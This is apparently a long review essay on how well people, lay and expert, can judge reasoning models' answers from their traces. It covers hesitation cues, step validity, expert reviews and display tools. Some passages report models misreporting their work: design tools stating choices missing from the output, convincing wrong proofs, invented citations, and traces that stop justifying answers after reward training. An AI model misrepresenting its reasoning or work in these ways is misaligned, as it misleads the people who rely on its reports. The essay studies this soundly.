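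The experiment has two weaknesses. The list of markers included ordinary words such as "I", "we", "let" and "using", so the researchers blocked much more than signs of hesitation. They also stopped every response at 4,096 tokens. If blocking the markers made traces shorter, more of them would have finished within the limit, and accuracy could have risen for that reason alone.

*Oops, Wait* found a clearer drop in accuracy in larger models. Blocking the words associated with wrong answers, including "wait" and "alternatively", lowered average accuracy from 81.0% to 77.3% for R1-32B and from 74.7% to 70.1% for QwQ-32B. These words probably often appear because the model is struggling, and sometimes help it reach the right answer.

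### Corrections and stated doubt

Nyandwi, Mathur and colleagues (2026), in *Amplified Does Not Mean Predictive*, studied what models do in a trace as well as which words they use. They collected 15,282 responses from 15 open-weight models on six benchmarks and had GPT-4o label each one for behaviors such as self-correction. For each behavior, they calculated its "lift":

lift = accuracy when the behavior is present − accuracy when it is absent

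They also made a stricter comparison by having one model, Qwen3-4B, answer 250 mathematics problems eight times each and calculating the difference between attempts at the same problem.

| Behavior | Lift across text models and problems | Difference within the same problem |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence fits the strength of the reasoning | +79.6 points | +30.5 points |
| Corrects an earlier step | +12.4 points | +26.7 points |
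| Considers alternatives | +1.0 point | +4.8 points |
| Expresses doubt or confusion | −13.9 points | +0.6 points |

Traces that express more doubt are more likely to end in wrong answers when compared across different problems, but not when compared on the same problem. This is probably because models express more doubt on hard problems. A "maybe" or a "hmm" is therefore weak evidence of an error to a reader who already knows that the problem is hard. However, the second column covers only one small model, and Wang found that failed traces on the visual puzzles contained more hedging even among traces of the same length from the same model on the same puzzle.

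Self-correction is a better sign. Among attempts at the same problem, Qwen3-4B was right about 27 points more often when it corrected an earlier step. This is consistent with the results for "wait", because a model can write "wait" and then repeat its mistake, or correct itself without using the word. *What Characterizes Effective Reasoning?* also helps explain the difference between the two results. It found that, across ten models, the share of steps that belonged to failed approaches predicted accuracy better than either length or the amount of reviewing. A good solution can include a repaired error, like the 79.20 in the jacket problem, but a trace that consists mostly of failed approaches is more worrying.

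The top row of the table is much less useful than it looks. GPT-4o received the correct answer along with the model's response, then judged whether the model's confidence fitted its reasoning. It could easily have labeled a confident trace overconfident because the answer was wrong. Having the correct answer could also have affected the self-correction labels, if GPT-4o was less likely to label a change a correction when it didn't lead to the correct answer. Users don't have the correct answer, so they probably couldn't achieve figures this high.

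Nyandwi and colleagues also measured how often models reached the right answer when their reasoning contained at least one detected failure. Reasoning models did so 40.8% of the time on the mathematics benchmark and 16.8% on MMLU-Pro, so a fault in a trace is a stronger reason to reject the answer in some subjects than in others. These figures somewhat overstate how often models recover from a failure, because the list of failures includes "lucky guess", which is defined as a right answer with wrong reasoning.

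### Traces that a program can check

A reader might check whether every step is valid rather than rely on cues. To test how much this could reveal, researchers need a dependable way to grade the steps. *Position* (2025), an essay from Kambhampati's group, notes that few if any evaluations of large reasoning models try to check their traces. Ordinary traces are too long and ambiguous for a program to grade, so the group and its collaborators trained small models on problems where a program can check each step.

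In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and colleagues (2025) trained a model to solve mazes on a 30 by 30 grid. The training traces recorded every step of A*, a standard search algorithm that keeps a list of cells to explore and always picks the most promising one. After training, the model wrote its own search trace and then a path through the maze. A program replayed the trace and rejected it at the first illegal operation, such as exploring a wall.

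On mazes like those in its training, one model found a working path 79.9% of the time, and 97.7% of those paths came with a valid trace. A model trained on a less regular type of maze found a path 56.2% of the time, and 81.1% of those paths had valid traces. Validity fell sharply in a separate test with mazes that required longer searches than any in training. There, the model found a path 16.2% of the time, and 51.8% of those paths had valid traces.

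Reinforcement learning could widen the gap between correct answers and valid traces. When the researchers trained the second model further by rewarding correct paths, its success rate rose from 56.2% to 89.1%, but the share of successes with valid traces fell from 81.1% to 43.4%. The other model's traces stayed about as valid as before, so the decline is not inevitable.

The length of these models' traces was also a poor guide to a maze's difficulty. On familiar mazes, trace length correlated moderately (0.40) with the length of the search that A* needed, but on unfamiliar ones the correlation was only 0.02.

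*Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* did the same for school-style word problems, in which each quantity depends on others. In one example, the task is to find how many organs a salt marsh has, given the number of manatees there and facts about their organs. A small model was trained on valid solutions of up to 15 operations, then tested on problems with up to 23. The program checked that each step used the right quantities and got the arithmetic right. The percentages and AUROCs below are calculated from the paper's counts for 4,096 problems at each level.

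| Operations needed | Answers that were right | Valid traces with a wrong answer | Invalid traces with a right answer | AUROC of validity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 98.8% | 0.5% | 41% (20 of 49) | 0.79 |
| 20 | 83.3% | 4.0% | 32% | 0.87 |
| 23 | 58.0% | 6.3% | 32% | 0.81 |

At 23 operations, for example, 1,626 of 2,376 right answers had valid traces (68.4%), and 1,611 of 1,720 wrong answers had invalid ones (93.7%). These two shares average 81%.

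So even on the hardest problems, a valid trace was very good evidence that the answer was right. It wasn't perfect evidence, partly because the program didn't check how a step combined its quantities. A trace that added two numbers when it should have multiplied them could pass, so some traces that passed but had wrong answers contained a mistake that a careful reader might have caught.

An invalid trace was weaker evidence against the answer, since about a third of invalid traces on the harder problems still reached the right answer. Many did so by luck, which the arithmetic in these problems made unusually likely. All quantities wrap around to 0 after 22, like hours on a clock, so two of them often have the same value and zeros are common. Of the 750 invalid traces with right answers on problems with 23 operations, 234 used a wrong quantity that happened to have the right value or lead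 to it, and 119 contained a wrong value that the model later multiplied by zero. Such coincidences are rarer in ordinary problems, although a random guess on a multiple-choice question with four options is still right a quarter of the time.

None of these 750 traces failed because of an arithmetic error. In about half of them, each step looked fine by itself, and the fault appeared only when the program compared the trace with the problem. A reader who checked only the sums would have approved them. The invented hospital trace has a similar weakness, because the calculation could be correct even if the 4,200 people in the table are not all nurses.

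Results from these small models may not apply to the best current ones. Yeadon and colleagues found that right answers in the physics solutions they examined almost always rested on valid arguments. In one of the two exceptions, the model gave a faulty reason for how a mute changes a violin's frequency, but its answer was right because the mute's added mass shifts the frequency in the same direction. Such cases may be rare in tidy solutions by strong models, but nobody has measured how common they are in long raw traces.

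### Can meaningless traces help?

The same two papers tested whether a trace has to make sense for the model to benefit from it. In the maze experiment, the researchers paired each training maze with the trace of a different maze. The resulting models never produced a valid trace, yet they found correct paths about as often as models trained on matching traces, and in some cases much more often (89.1% against 56.2%).

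On the word problems, the result depended on difficulty. A model trained on swapped traces correctly answered 82% of problems with up to 15 operations, but most of these were short. On problems that needed all 15, it got only 20% right, compared with 99% for the model trained on proper traces. The content of a trace therefore seems to matter more when a problem requires many dependent steps.

These results show that models can answer better after writing a trace even when the trace is not a sound justification of the answer. They don't predict how often users will see a meaningless trace, because no company trains its products on swapped traces.

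### When the answer departs from the trace

Readers can sometimes catch a wrong answer without checking the reasoning, because the answer doesn't follow from it. In 8.2% of one maze model's responses and 6.7% of the other's, the search trace obeyed the rules but the model's final path differed from the one in the trace.

Mismatches were much more common among failed attempts at counting. Of the 697 wrong traces that *A minimal probe of task modeling in language models* examined, 434 (62%) gave a number that nobody could derive from the visible text. Some described the task without doing any arithmetic. Others broke off early, contradicted their own answer, or kept a number that had appeared before any counting began. It is therefore worth comparing the end of a trace with the answer, which takes seconds. A summary of the trace may hide a mismatch, though.

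When a model builds something, a user can compare its stated plans with the product. In *Design Theater*, Imteyaz, Imteyaz and colleagues (2026) gave 24 design tasks to five tools that generate web and app interfaces, including ChatGPT and Claude. As they work, the tools explain their design choices, such as readable colors and tabs that users can control from the keyboard. About 25% of these choices were missing from the finished interface. The figure was 34% for functional requirements, which concern how the interface behaves.

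These explanations are written for users, so the figures may not apply to raw traces. But they show the danger of assuming that a model carried out its stated plan. Missing functions are also harder to notice than missing colors, since a user has to try the keyboard to discover that it doesn't work on the tabs.

### How much an ideal reader could learn

*Read Your Own Mind* (2025) comes close to testing a perfect reader. A second AI model read only the trace of a DeepSeek model and tried to predict its final answer. An answer counted as doubtful when the predictions were spread over several possibilities. With traces of about 3,400 tokens, this method detected wrong answers with an AUROC of 0.841, compared with 0.851 for DeepSeek's own stated confidence. The trace therefore contained almost everything the model could report about its chances of being right.

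People seem to learn much less from the traces. Participants who read R1's traces on exam problems scored only about 0.66 on the same scale. The comparison is rough, because the questions were different and the participants knew little about the subjects, but it suggests that traces often contain useful signs that ordinary readers miss.

| Cue | Test | AUROC | Source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Length | Open-ended mathematics | 0.76–0.97 | *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* |
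| Length | Multiple choice | 0.52–0.80 | *Reasoning Concentrates Errors, and Self-Consistency Never Notices* |
| Validity of every step | Hardest word problems | 0.81 | Calculated from *Correct Answers, Invalid Traces* |
| AI reader's predictions | DeepSeek traces | 0.84 | *Read Your Own Mind* |

The tests used different models and questions, so the high scores for length don't mean that counting a trace's words works better than reading it. Mixing simple and hard problems can also raise the score for length without making length any better at separating right from wrong answers to the hard ones.

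Other signs of whether an answer is right are not visible in the text of the trace. *Tracing Uncertainty in Language Model "Reasoning"* (2026) used the model's uncertainty about each token to predict whether its answer to a school arithmetic problem would be right, with an AUROC as high as 0.80 after only 300 tokens. *How Do Answer Tokens Read Reasoning Traces?* (Chen, Liu and colleagues, 2026) examined which parts of the trace a model draws on as it writes its answer. In a sample of 100 solutions, the model drew on steadily later parts of the trace in 48 of the 50 right ones and only 4 of the 50 wrong ones.

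### What to conclude from a long, hesitant or sound trace

How far a cue should change a reader's mind also depends on how often the model is right to begin with. The calculation uses odds, the chance of being right divided by the chance of being wrong:

new odds = old odds × (how often right answers have the cue / how often wrong answers have it)

Suppose a model is right 90% of the time, so the odds of a right answer are 9 to 1. If the model backtracks in the last stretch of its trace, and the rates from the 2024 AIME problems apply, the odds fall to about 9 × 4.5/23, or 1.8 to 1. That is about a 64% chance of being right, which gives a reader good reason to check the answer. If there is no late backtracking, the chance rises only to about 92%, because most wrong traces don't end with backtracking either.

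Hesitation earlier in the trace deserves less weight, since almost every trace on a hard problem contains some. A trace much longer than the same model usually produces on similar questions can justify checking the answer, but length is never a reason to trust the answer more.

Knowing whether a trace is valid can change the odds further. At the rates found for the hardest word problems, a valid trace would raise the chance of a right answer from 90% to about 99%, and an invalid one would lower it to about 75%. But those rates come from a program that checked every step against the question. A reader who can't do that check, and can only tell that a trace reads well, should keep their estimate close to the original 90%.

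## Mathematicians, doctors and programmers reading traces

Experts should get more from a trace than the lay readers in most of the experiments so far. A doctor knows which symptoms a diagnosis has to explain, and a programmer knows which inputs tend to break a program, so both can check the trace against their own knowledge instead of relying on how fluent it sounds. Researchers have often asked experts to rate a model's reasoning, but they have much less often measured whether reading it improves experts' decisions. Good ratings don't show that it does, because a doctor could give a trace the top rating for logic and still follow it to the wrong diagnosis.

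### Mathematicians and convincing wrong proofs

Elliot Glazer of Epoch AI, a research group that tests models on hard mathematics, had the raw traces from a high-scoring run of OpenAI's o3-mini on expert-level problems. He described them as extremely long and thought the model did "a pretty good job" of catching its own errors and backtracking. This is one reader's impression, and it is more about how the model works than what a reader could do with the traces.

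Other expert reviews from 2025 cover the solutions that models present to the user. Expert graders for *Proof or Bluff?* (2025) marked several reasoning models' solutions to the six problems of that year's USA Mathematical Olympiad, which requires full proofs. Gemini 2.5 Pro scored 25%. Every other model scored less than 5%, or about 2 of the 42 points, even though the best models of the time could match top human competitors on tests that graded only the final number.

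Epoch AI also hired professional mathematicians to try out two models. Greta Panova and Bartosz Naskręcki used Grok 4 for *Evaluating Grok 4's math capabilities*, and Paata Ivanisvili and Dan Romik used a Google model for *Evaluating Gemini 2.5 Deep Think's math capabilities*. The models' developers paid for the reviews, but Epoch AI kept editorial control. The mathematicians gave opinions instead of scores, so there is no measure of how well they agreed.

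Naskręcki found that Grok 4 could write very convincing but wrong proofs, and said these could seriously sidetrack a working mathematician. Panova complained that it left out details, "mastering handwaving and proofs by intimidation". Some of the thirty mathematicians who tested o4-mini in Berkeley that spring similarly worried that people would trust the model too much, according to Scientific American's *At Secret Math Meeting, Researchers Struggle to Outsmart AI*.

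Grok 4 Heavy, a version of Grok 4 that runs several agents in parallel, gave a convincing but wrong proof for an olympiad problem. The problem asks for a proof that a ring of cupcakes can always be divided so that everyone gets enough of the flavors they like. The model turned this into a geometry problem and misapplied a theorem. According to Epoch AI, it proved that a suitable division exists if people can receive fractions of a cupcake, but the problem requires whole cupcakes. A reader has to keep the exact question in mind to notice this, because the conclusion is true and only slightly different from the one the problem asks for.

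Deep Think made the opposite kind of mistake on another problem, reaching the right answer with a wrong argument. A snail has to cross a board with 2,024 rows and 2,023 columns. Each row except the first and last contains one hidden monster, and no column has more than one. When the snail meets a monster, it goes back to the start but remembers where the monster was. The question is how many attempts the snail needs to be sure of getting across, and the answer, surprisingly, is three.

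Deep Think gave this answer in four of ten tries. Each solution had the snail go down two neighboring columns to find their monsters, and included an argument that some third attempt must succeed but no description of that attempt. The strategy fails if the two monsters are diagonally next to each other, because the snail can't be sure of slipping between them. Someone who checked only the number would accept these four solutions, which a mathematician reading the argument would mark wrong. A discussion in the Lean community's *Zulip Chat Archive* cites the mathematician Daniel Litt for the general point that guessing a numerical answer can be much easier than proving it.

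Expert readers can also form different impressions of the same model. Ivanisvili tried Deep Think on eight problems from his own research, and in six of them it cited work that didn't exist or didn't contain the claimed result. He concluded that he would have to check every reference by hand. Romik, who gave it different tasks, found its references accurate.

These reviews describe the mistakes that mathematicians caught, so they can't show how many the mathematicians missed. To find out, researchers would have to give mathematicians proofs or traces with planted errors, without telling them where the errors are. No known trial has measured whether mathematicians make better decisions, such as which proofs to accept, with a trace than without one.

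### What doctors think of clinical reasoning

Medical reviewers have usually worked with fixed questions and rating scales, which makes their judgments easier to compare. *Punching Above Its Weight* compared DeepSeek-R1 and OpenAI's o1 on questions about pancreatic cancer. The raters found the two models' answers equally accurate, with a median score of 5 for both, but they gave R1 full points for reasoning on 75% of its responses and o1 on only 5%.

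Part of this gap may come from what the raters could see, since R1 shows its raw trace and OpenAI hid o1's. R1's responses were also more than twice as long, with a median of 544 characters against 248. Raters judged the two models' reasoning very differently in quality, but the study found no detectable difference in accuracy. Almost all the answers seem to have been good, so the study couldn't test whether the ratings could help people recognize bad ones.

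Doctors may at least be able to separate substance from style. In an evaluation of a small medical model called MedGuideX, described in *MedGuideX* (2026), two physicians each compared 20 pairs of anonymized responses. The percentages in the paper fit the following counts:

| Quality | MedGuideX preferred | Other response preferred | Ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Completeness | 36 | 3 | 1 |
| Validity | 23 | 6 | 11 |
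| Faithfulness to the evidence | 17 | 3 | 20 |
| Clarity | 17 | 16 | 7 |

The physicians nearly always found MedGuideX's reasoning more complete but were evenly divided over which response was clearer. Lay readers in the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues tended to accept answers when they found the text helpful, whether or not the answers were right. A doctor who notices that a clear argument is missing something has a reason to question the answer. But the comparison included only two physicians, and it doesn't show whether they would have rejected a wrong diagnosis.

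Other ratings come closer to measuring trust. In *Improving Clinical Diagnosis with Counterfactual Multi-Agent Reasoning* (2026), two licensed physicians read 12 pairs of summarized traces and chose the one in each pair that gave them more confidence in the diagnostic process. The paper concludes that the preferred traces are more "reliable", but the physicians' confidence is not evidence of that.

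A better approach is to score the argument and the conclusion separately. *From Answers to Arguments* (2026) did this with traces for 50 cases. Board-certified clinicians, who didn't know which model had written each trace, rated six parts of the argument from 1 to 5. The researchers used the rating for the diagnosis itself to calculate an accuracy score, and the ratings for the other five parts, such as the evidence and the reasons linking it to the diagnosis, to calculate a separate "TrustScore". With separate scores, researchers can find traces that contain a good argument for a wrong diagnosis, which are the ones most likely to mislead a doctor.

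### The faults experts find

In *DeepSeek-R1 outperforms Gemini 2.0 Pro, OpenAI o1, and o3-mini*, two ophthalmologists classified the reasoning errors in traces where R1, o1, o3-mini and Gemini 2.0 Pro got medical questions wrong. On diagnosis questions, the two most common causes of error in every model were ignoring an important part of the patient's history and ignoring an important clinical sign. On treatment questions, the models most often misread medical data or recommended a treatment other than the usual first choice.

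Suppose a question describes a patient with a painful red eye who had eye surgery four days earlier. A trace might discuss the redness and pain sensibly and settle on a common infection of the eye's surface without mentioning the surgery. Every sentence could be true, so a lay reader would have no reason to object, but an eye doctor would immediately wonder about a much more dangerous infection inside the eye.

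Programmers find similar gaps. In *An Empirical Study of Reasoning Steps in Thinking Code LLMs*, Xue, Uddin and Wang (2025) had 21 participants judge how six reasoning models, including R1, o3-mini and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, planned their solutions to 100 programming tasks. Three participants independently rated each of the 600 traces for efficiency, logic and completeness.

About 267 of the traces (44.5%) were incomplete, and 193 (32.2%) failed to deal with unusual inputs, such as an empty list or a missing file. One task was to write a function that doubles every number in a piece of data, including numbers inside longer strings, so "room 12" would become "room 24", but a model planned to double only strings made up entirely of digits. Contradictions and other breaks in logic were relatively rare.

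Lay readers are worst at spotting omissions, as Park and colleagues found with moral scenes. Experts have an advantage because they have an idea of what a complete argument should contain. But the ophthalmologists and programmers were looking for faults, and the ophthalmologists presumably knew from the answer key which answers were wrong. A doctor reading a trace between appointments has no answer key and little time to look for faults.

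A fault in the trace also doesn't necessarily mean that the result is wrong. One model's plan for calculating a correlation lost marks because it didn't check for missing columns, but the task never mentioned them, so the resulting program could still have done everything required. Across the 86 ordinary tasks, completeness ratings had a correlation of only −0.096 with failure, accounting for about 1% of the variation. On the 14 hard tasks it was −0.219, or about 5%. The participants may have been good judges of thorough planning, but their ratings would barely help a user predict which programs would fail.

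The texts in this study were also much easier to read than raw traces. Xue and colleagues considered raw traces too long and hard to interpret for people to evaluate, so they instructed each model to present its reasoning in numbered steps, about six on average. This included DeepSeek-R1, which supplies its raw trace separately.

### How well expert readers agree

| Readers | What they judged | Agreement |
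|---|---|---|
| Two ophthalmologists | Causes of wrong answers | 0.885 |
| Raters of pancreatic cancer responses | Accuracy, coherence and safety | 0.813 |
| Raters of pancreatic cancer responses | Logic and handling of errors | 0.624 |
| Three participants per programming task | Logic | 0.934 |
| Three participants per programming task | Efficiency | 0.926 |
| Three participants per programming task | Completeness | 0.863 |

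The medical figures are Cohen's kappa, which has the same scale as Fleiss' kappa. Raters of the pancreatic cancer responses agreed less about the reasoning than about the answers, although the two uncertainty ranges overlap slightly.

The programming figures are intraclass correlations, which measure how much of the variation in ratings comes from real differences between the things rated, and how much from differences between raters. They look higher partly because they describe the average of three people's ratings. A programmer using a coding tool normally reads alone. The reliability of one person's rating can be worked out from the reliability of the average of *k* people:

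single rating = average / [*k* − (*k* − 1) × average]

This gives 0.863 / (3 − 2 × 0.863), or about 0.68, for completeness, compared with about 0.83 for logic and 0.81 for efficiency. Experts agree least about incompleteness, the fault they find most often, probably because it depends on what the reader thinks a good plan should include.

The ophthalmologists agreed closely when sorting errors into types, but that also doesn't mean doctors could easily point to the sentence where a trace goes wrong. Yeadon and colleagues' annotators had to pick the exact step of the first error, and they often disagreed.

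### Do doctors decide better with a trace?

Several experiments have measured doctors' decisions with help from an AI, but no known experiment separates the effect of the trace from the effect of the answer. *Bridging the experience gap*, a controlled study, comes close. Junior anesthesiologists became more accurate with DeepSeek-R1's help, and the difference in safety between them and their senior colleagues was no longer statistically significant.

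The paper attributes much of the improvement to R1's chain of thought, which it describes as close to an anesthesiologist's own logic. For example, when a patient's circulation was unstable, R1 first ruled out a shortage of blood volume and then considered how strongly the heart was contracting. Reading this seems useful for a junior doctor, but R1 also gave an answer, and a doctor who copied a good answer without reading the trace would become more accurate too. To find out what the trace added, researchers would have to give another group the same answers without it.

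R1's mistakes in this study included wrong doses, overlooked contraindications (reasons not to give a patient a particular drug) and misjudged timing of a drug's effects. The paper sensibly recommends an automatic check for contraindications and more training in checking doses, neither of which depends on doctors finding the mistake by reading the trace.

In *End-to-End Agentic RAG System Training for Traceable Diagnostic Reasoning* (2025), physicians made diagnoses with help from Deep-DxSearch, a system that displays its steps as it searches medical records and literature. They also rated its transparency and preferred it to the alternatives. In a separate part of the study, physicians evaluated its reasoning on 110 cases, with 942 steps in total. Deep-DxSearch could improve a doctor's accuracy by finding better evidence or suggesting a better diagnosis, so comparing it with another assistant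 can't isolate the effect of displaying its steps. Physicians also needed time to review the evidence it retrieved.

Cited sources give doctors more solid evidence to check than a trace does. In *Large language models improve physician accuracy but lead to false reliance* (2026), physicians first answered 16 questions alone, then saw the answers chosen by an AI called CORA and the documents it cited. They judged whether each document supported CORA's answer and could change their own answers, but were not told whether CORA was right. The physicians became more accurate overall, but they also relied on some of CORA's wrong answers.

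They did so even though the task made them consider the evidence for every answer. This may be because they knew CORA's answer before they read the documents, and it is easy to find support in a text for an answer you already know. Doctors who see a model's answer before reading its trace have the same problem. The study had no group that received some other kind of help, so part of the gain in accuracy could have come from thinking about each question twice.

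*A prospective clinical feasibility study of a conversational diagnostic AI* (2026) argues that giving doctors traces is unlikely to improve their diagnoses. The researchers analyzed traces from an AI that talked to patients at a primary care clinic. They found that the AI's confidence grew as a conversation went on, but that more confident diagnoses were no more likely to be right. The spread of its beliefs over possible diagnoses didn't predict accuracy either.

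This is a good reason for doctors to ignore how confident a trace sounds, but a weaker reason to think traces can't help them, because a trace also contains facts and arguments. A doctor who reads that the AI dismissed a blood clot because the patient hadn't traveled might remember that the patient recently had a long operation. The researchers didn't test how doctors act when shown traces, so their conclusion is a prediction.

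A trial could test this by giving two groups of doctors the same cases and the same AI diagnoses, some of them wrong, and showing the trace to only one group. The researchers would then count how often each group followed the right diagnoses and the wrong ones. Including both junior and senior doctors would be useful because junior doctors have more to learn from a sound trace but may also find it harder to notice when something is missing from a bad one.

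### When programmers open the trace

Programmers often decide whether to read a trace after seeing the result. *Useful but Unwieldy* (Catalan, Dizon and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 36 software engineers, ten of them students, about the traces of coding agents. Each participant read one sample conversation with Cline, an agent that works inside a code editor. The researchers then interviewed four of them for about 15 minutes each.

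One engineer with more than ten years of experience said that the trace made his work worse when the agent's output was correct, but became important when the output contained errors. Another recalled scanning the trace to find out what had happened when the agent produced nothing else. Others found traces too long, circular or full of unfamiliar terms, and one said that the agent seemed to be talking to itself.

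Catalan and colleagues describe the trace as indispensable for transparency, finding errors and trust, which is hard to reconcile with participants saying they normally ignore it. Participants were also told that a chain of thought helps models give more accurate answers before giving their opinions, which could have made them more favorable. The survey relied on engineers' accounts of what they do and didn't measure whether anyone found more bugs.

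Still, the habit makes sense, because when a program crashes, the programmer already knows that something is wrong and wants to find the cause. The trace may contain the misunderstanding behind the bug, as in the plan to double only strings made entirely of digits. This is an easier task than lay readers faced in most experiments, where they had to decide from the text whether anything was wrong.

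This habit helps only with errors that cause a noticeable failure. A program that can't handle empty files may work perfectly until somebody gives it one. Xue and colleagues found that unhandled inputs of this kind were the most common fault in the models' plans, so a programmer who opens the trace only after a failure will miss many problems that were visible in it from the start. Reading the plan first would help, particularly when the programmer knows which unusual inputs to expect.

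Using an agent may also make programmers less able to check its work. In *(Im)Paired Programming* (2026), some participants built websites with coding agents and others without. The researchers then asked them questions about their own code and had them extend it without an agent. Agents made people more productive but left them understanding less of what they had built. The study didn't vary whether people could see a trace, so it can't show whether reading one would have helped. But an engineer who doesn't understand the existing code is less able to notice when a plan for changing it leaves something out.

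No known trial in software isolates the effect of seeing the trace either. The closest is the code-review experiment by Gao and colleagues, but its participants read explanations instead of traces, and the AI was always right.

### Checks that don't depend on the trace

Experts in these fields also differ in what else they can use to find out whether an answer is right.

| Field | Check | When the result arrives | What it can miss |
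|---|---|---|---|
| Mathematics | A program checks a formal proof | Once someone has written the formal proof | A formal statement that differs from the intended question |
| Programming | Tests run the code | Usually within minutes | Situations that nobody wrote a test for |
| Medicine | A diagnostic test, a specialist or the patient's outcome | Hours to years later | Cases where the patient recovers despite a wrong diagnosis, or gets worse despite a right one |

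Mathematics has the strongest check of the three fields. In Lean, a language for writing formal proofs, a program verifies that each step follows from earlier ones. *Calabi-Yau at 50* (2026) argues that AI can now check mathematics with Lean better than people can. If Lean accepts a proof, mathematicians don't need to read the model's trace to know the proof is valid, though they might still read it to learn where the idea came from.

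Someone still has to check the formal statement whose proof Lean has verified. In the cupcake problem, if the formal statement allowed fractions of a cupcake, Lean would accept a valid proof that allowed them too. One solution is to write the statements before any model attempts a proof, so that experts need to check each statement only once, however many proofs the models submit. Epoch AI wrote the statements first for 68 open problems associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, which it announced in September 2026 and describes in *AI in math*.

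Experts still have to check proofs written in ordinary language. In February 2026, OpenAI published its solutions to the ten problems of First Proof, a challenge set by mathematicians. Its models had worked on them for a week with feedback from human experts, but the company still could only estimate which proofs were right. According to Scientific American, its chief scientist thought six of the solutions had a high chance of being right, and mathematicians then pointed out possible holes.

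Tests quickly show programmers whether a program works, but only in the situations they cover. A test with ordinary data wouldn't reveal that a program mishandles an empty file, and an agent that writes both the program and its tests could easily overlook that case in both. The trace is most useful for finding these gaps, since it shows which situations the model considered, and a programmer can write a test for any that it left out.

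Medicine has no check that works as quickly for every case. In the primary care study, a diagnostic test had confirmed only some of the final diagnoses used to judge the AI. A specialist had made others, and the rest were presumptive, meaning that a doctor had treated the most likely explanation as correct. A doctor checking the AI's answer before starting treatment may have little to go on except the patient, their own knowledge and what the AI has written. Traces could therefore matter more in medicine than in mathematics or programming, but misreading them could also do more harm.

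Doctors can still check parts of an answer by looking up a dose or a contraindication in seconds, or by asking a second model. In *Medical reasoning in LLMs*, R1 answered 93 of 100 diagnostic questions correctly, and ChatGPT-4o correctly answered six of the seven that R1 got wrong. A doctor who had asked both models would have seen different answers on at least six of those seven questions, without reading either model's reasoning.

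The researchers tried ChatGPT-4o only on the questions that R1 got wrong, so it is unknown how often it would have disagreed with R1's correct answers. If it had disagreed with 15% of those 93 answers, the two models would have differed on about 20 of the 100 cases: 14 that R1 got right and the six errors. R1 would have been wrong in only about 30% of these disagreements, but a doctor would have 20 cases to check instead of 100. The doctor could then use the traces to see why the models disagreed, which is a more specific task than looking for an unknown error in one long text.

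### What newer models have changed

The 2025 reviews of mathematical reasoning are now mainly of historical interest. FrontierMath's hardest tier has 48 research-level problems, not counting public samples. Grok 4 solved one in 2025, and Deep Think solved five later that year. In May 2026, a Google system described in *AI co-mathematician* (2026) solved 23. Mathematicians also use AI much more. According to Epoch AI, 25% of new mathematics preprints acknowledged using it in August 2026, up from 4% in April, and 6% credited it with a substantial contribution to the research.

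Reading every trace for errors becomes less worthwhile as models improve. Participants in the study by Xue and colleagues took 12 to 15 minutes to judge the six short traces for each task, or a little over two minutes per trace. At two minutes each, an expert who caught every error would read for about 20 minutes per wrong answer found if one answer in ten were wrong, and for more than three hours if one in a hundred were wrong. Raw traces are many times longer than these. For a common task with a good test suite, writing more tests would be a better use of that time.

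The remaining errors may also be harder to see. A model that no longer makes mistakes in arithmetic can still prove a slightly different theorem from the one it was given or overlook part of a patient's history, and experts have to know the subject well to notice these errors. Nobody seems to have measured whether experts find a smaller share of the errors in newer models' reasoning.

Many of the medical ratings are of R1 and o1, which are old by late 2026. Newer models probably make fewer of the mistakes that the ophthalmologists found. They may also give doctors less to check, since a summary of a model's reasoning could leave out the sentence in which it dismissed a symptom.

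## Displays designed to help people check a trace

Several research groups have changed how a trace looks on screen instead of summarizing it, for example by grouping the reasoning into sections, drawing it as a diagram or marking suspect steps in red. People generally find these displays easier to use than plain text. But only one of the experiments below showed that a display helped people find more errors, and the solutions in that experiment were just four to seven steps long.

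### How people read a long trace

In *When the Chain Breaks*, the nine experienced users mentioned earlier looked for the errors in a sample trace and described their approach in a survey. One first checked whether the model's plan was reasonable, another started with the key assumptions and results, and a third began by looking for repetition as a sign that the model was struggling. Four of the nine had trouble tracing a conclusion back to its premises because the model had changed direction or corrected itself in between. To check a claim, some searched the web or relied on what they already knew.

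In *RETRACE*, Felder, Miller and colleagues (2025) had four experts try plain traces and three early designs that added short summaries. With the new designs, all four read the summaries first and opened the full text only where something interested them.

This habit saves time, but it makes readers depend on the summaries. If a summary leaves out a guess, as in the hospital example, readers have no reason to open the text below it. Most participants in both studies were researchers or engineers, so other users may read traces differently.

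### Layouts that make a trace easier to follow

Felder and colleagues' tool, ReTrace, splits a raw DeepSeek-R1 trace into numbered steps at the line breaks. Gemini 2.5 Pro then groups the steps into phases that Marjanović and colleagues found in R1's traces: defining the problem, reaching a first solution, rechecking it and giving the final answer. Gemini also divides each phase into smaller parts, such as "Pausing to Rethink", and writes a short summary of each. The reader sees the phase summaries first and can click through to the original text.

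ReTrace has two layouts. One fills the screen with colored blocks, one for each phase, and the other arranges the phases along a timeline, where phases with more steps take up more space. Felder and colleagues compared both layouts with the raw text by having 18 participants each read three traces, one in each display.

| | Raw text | Blocks | Timeline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quality of participants' summaries of the model's strategy (0–2, median) | 1.0 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
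| Ease of the task (1–7, median) | 4 | 5 | 6 |
| Workload (0–100, median) | 20.5 | 12.5 | 15 |
| Found the step where the model became confident | 11 of 18 | 13 of 18 | 8 of 18 |
| Judged the answer's correctness accurately | 17 of 18 | 17 of 18 | 16 of 18 |

People found the task significantly easier with ReTrace's timeline than with raw text, and their workload was significantly lower with its blocks. All but one preferred a ReTrace layout to the raw text, which one participant compared to "a book without chapters". The layouts didn't make people significantly faster, perhaps because clicking and exploring took up the time they saved on reading.

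Participants also estimated how much of each trace the model had spent on rechecking. Their median error was 14.6 percentage points with raw text and 0.3 with either layout, but the layouts displayed the share, so people only had to read it off. Rechecking made up 65% of the steps in one trace and 88% in another, which surprised several participants. Some trusted the model less after seeing so many repeated checks, while most said that understanding the process made them more confident.

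People judged correctness accurately 88.9% to 94.4% of the time in every condition, which left little room for improvement. The questions were very easy, such as how many clips Natalia sold in total if she sold 48 in April and half as many in May. All three of the model's answers also seem to have been right, because one participant remarked that the model had solved every problem by the end of the second phase. If so, a reader who believed everything would have got a perfect score, and the experiment couldn't test whether the layouts help people reject a wrong answer.

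### Steps that users can change

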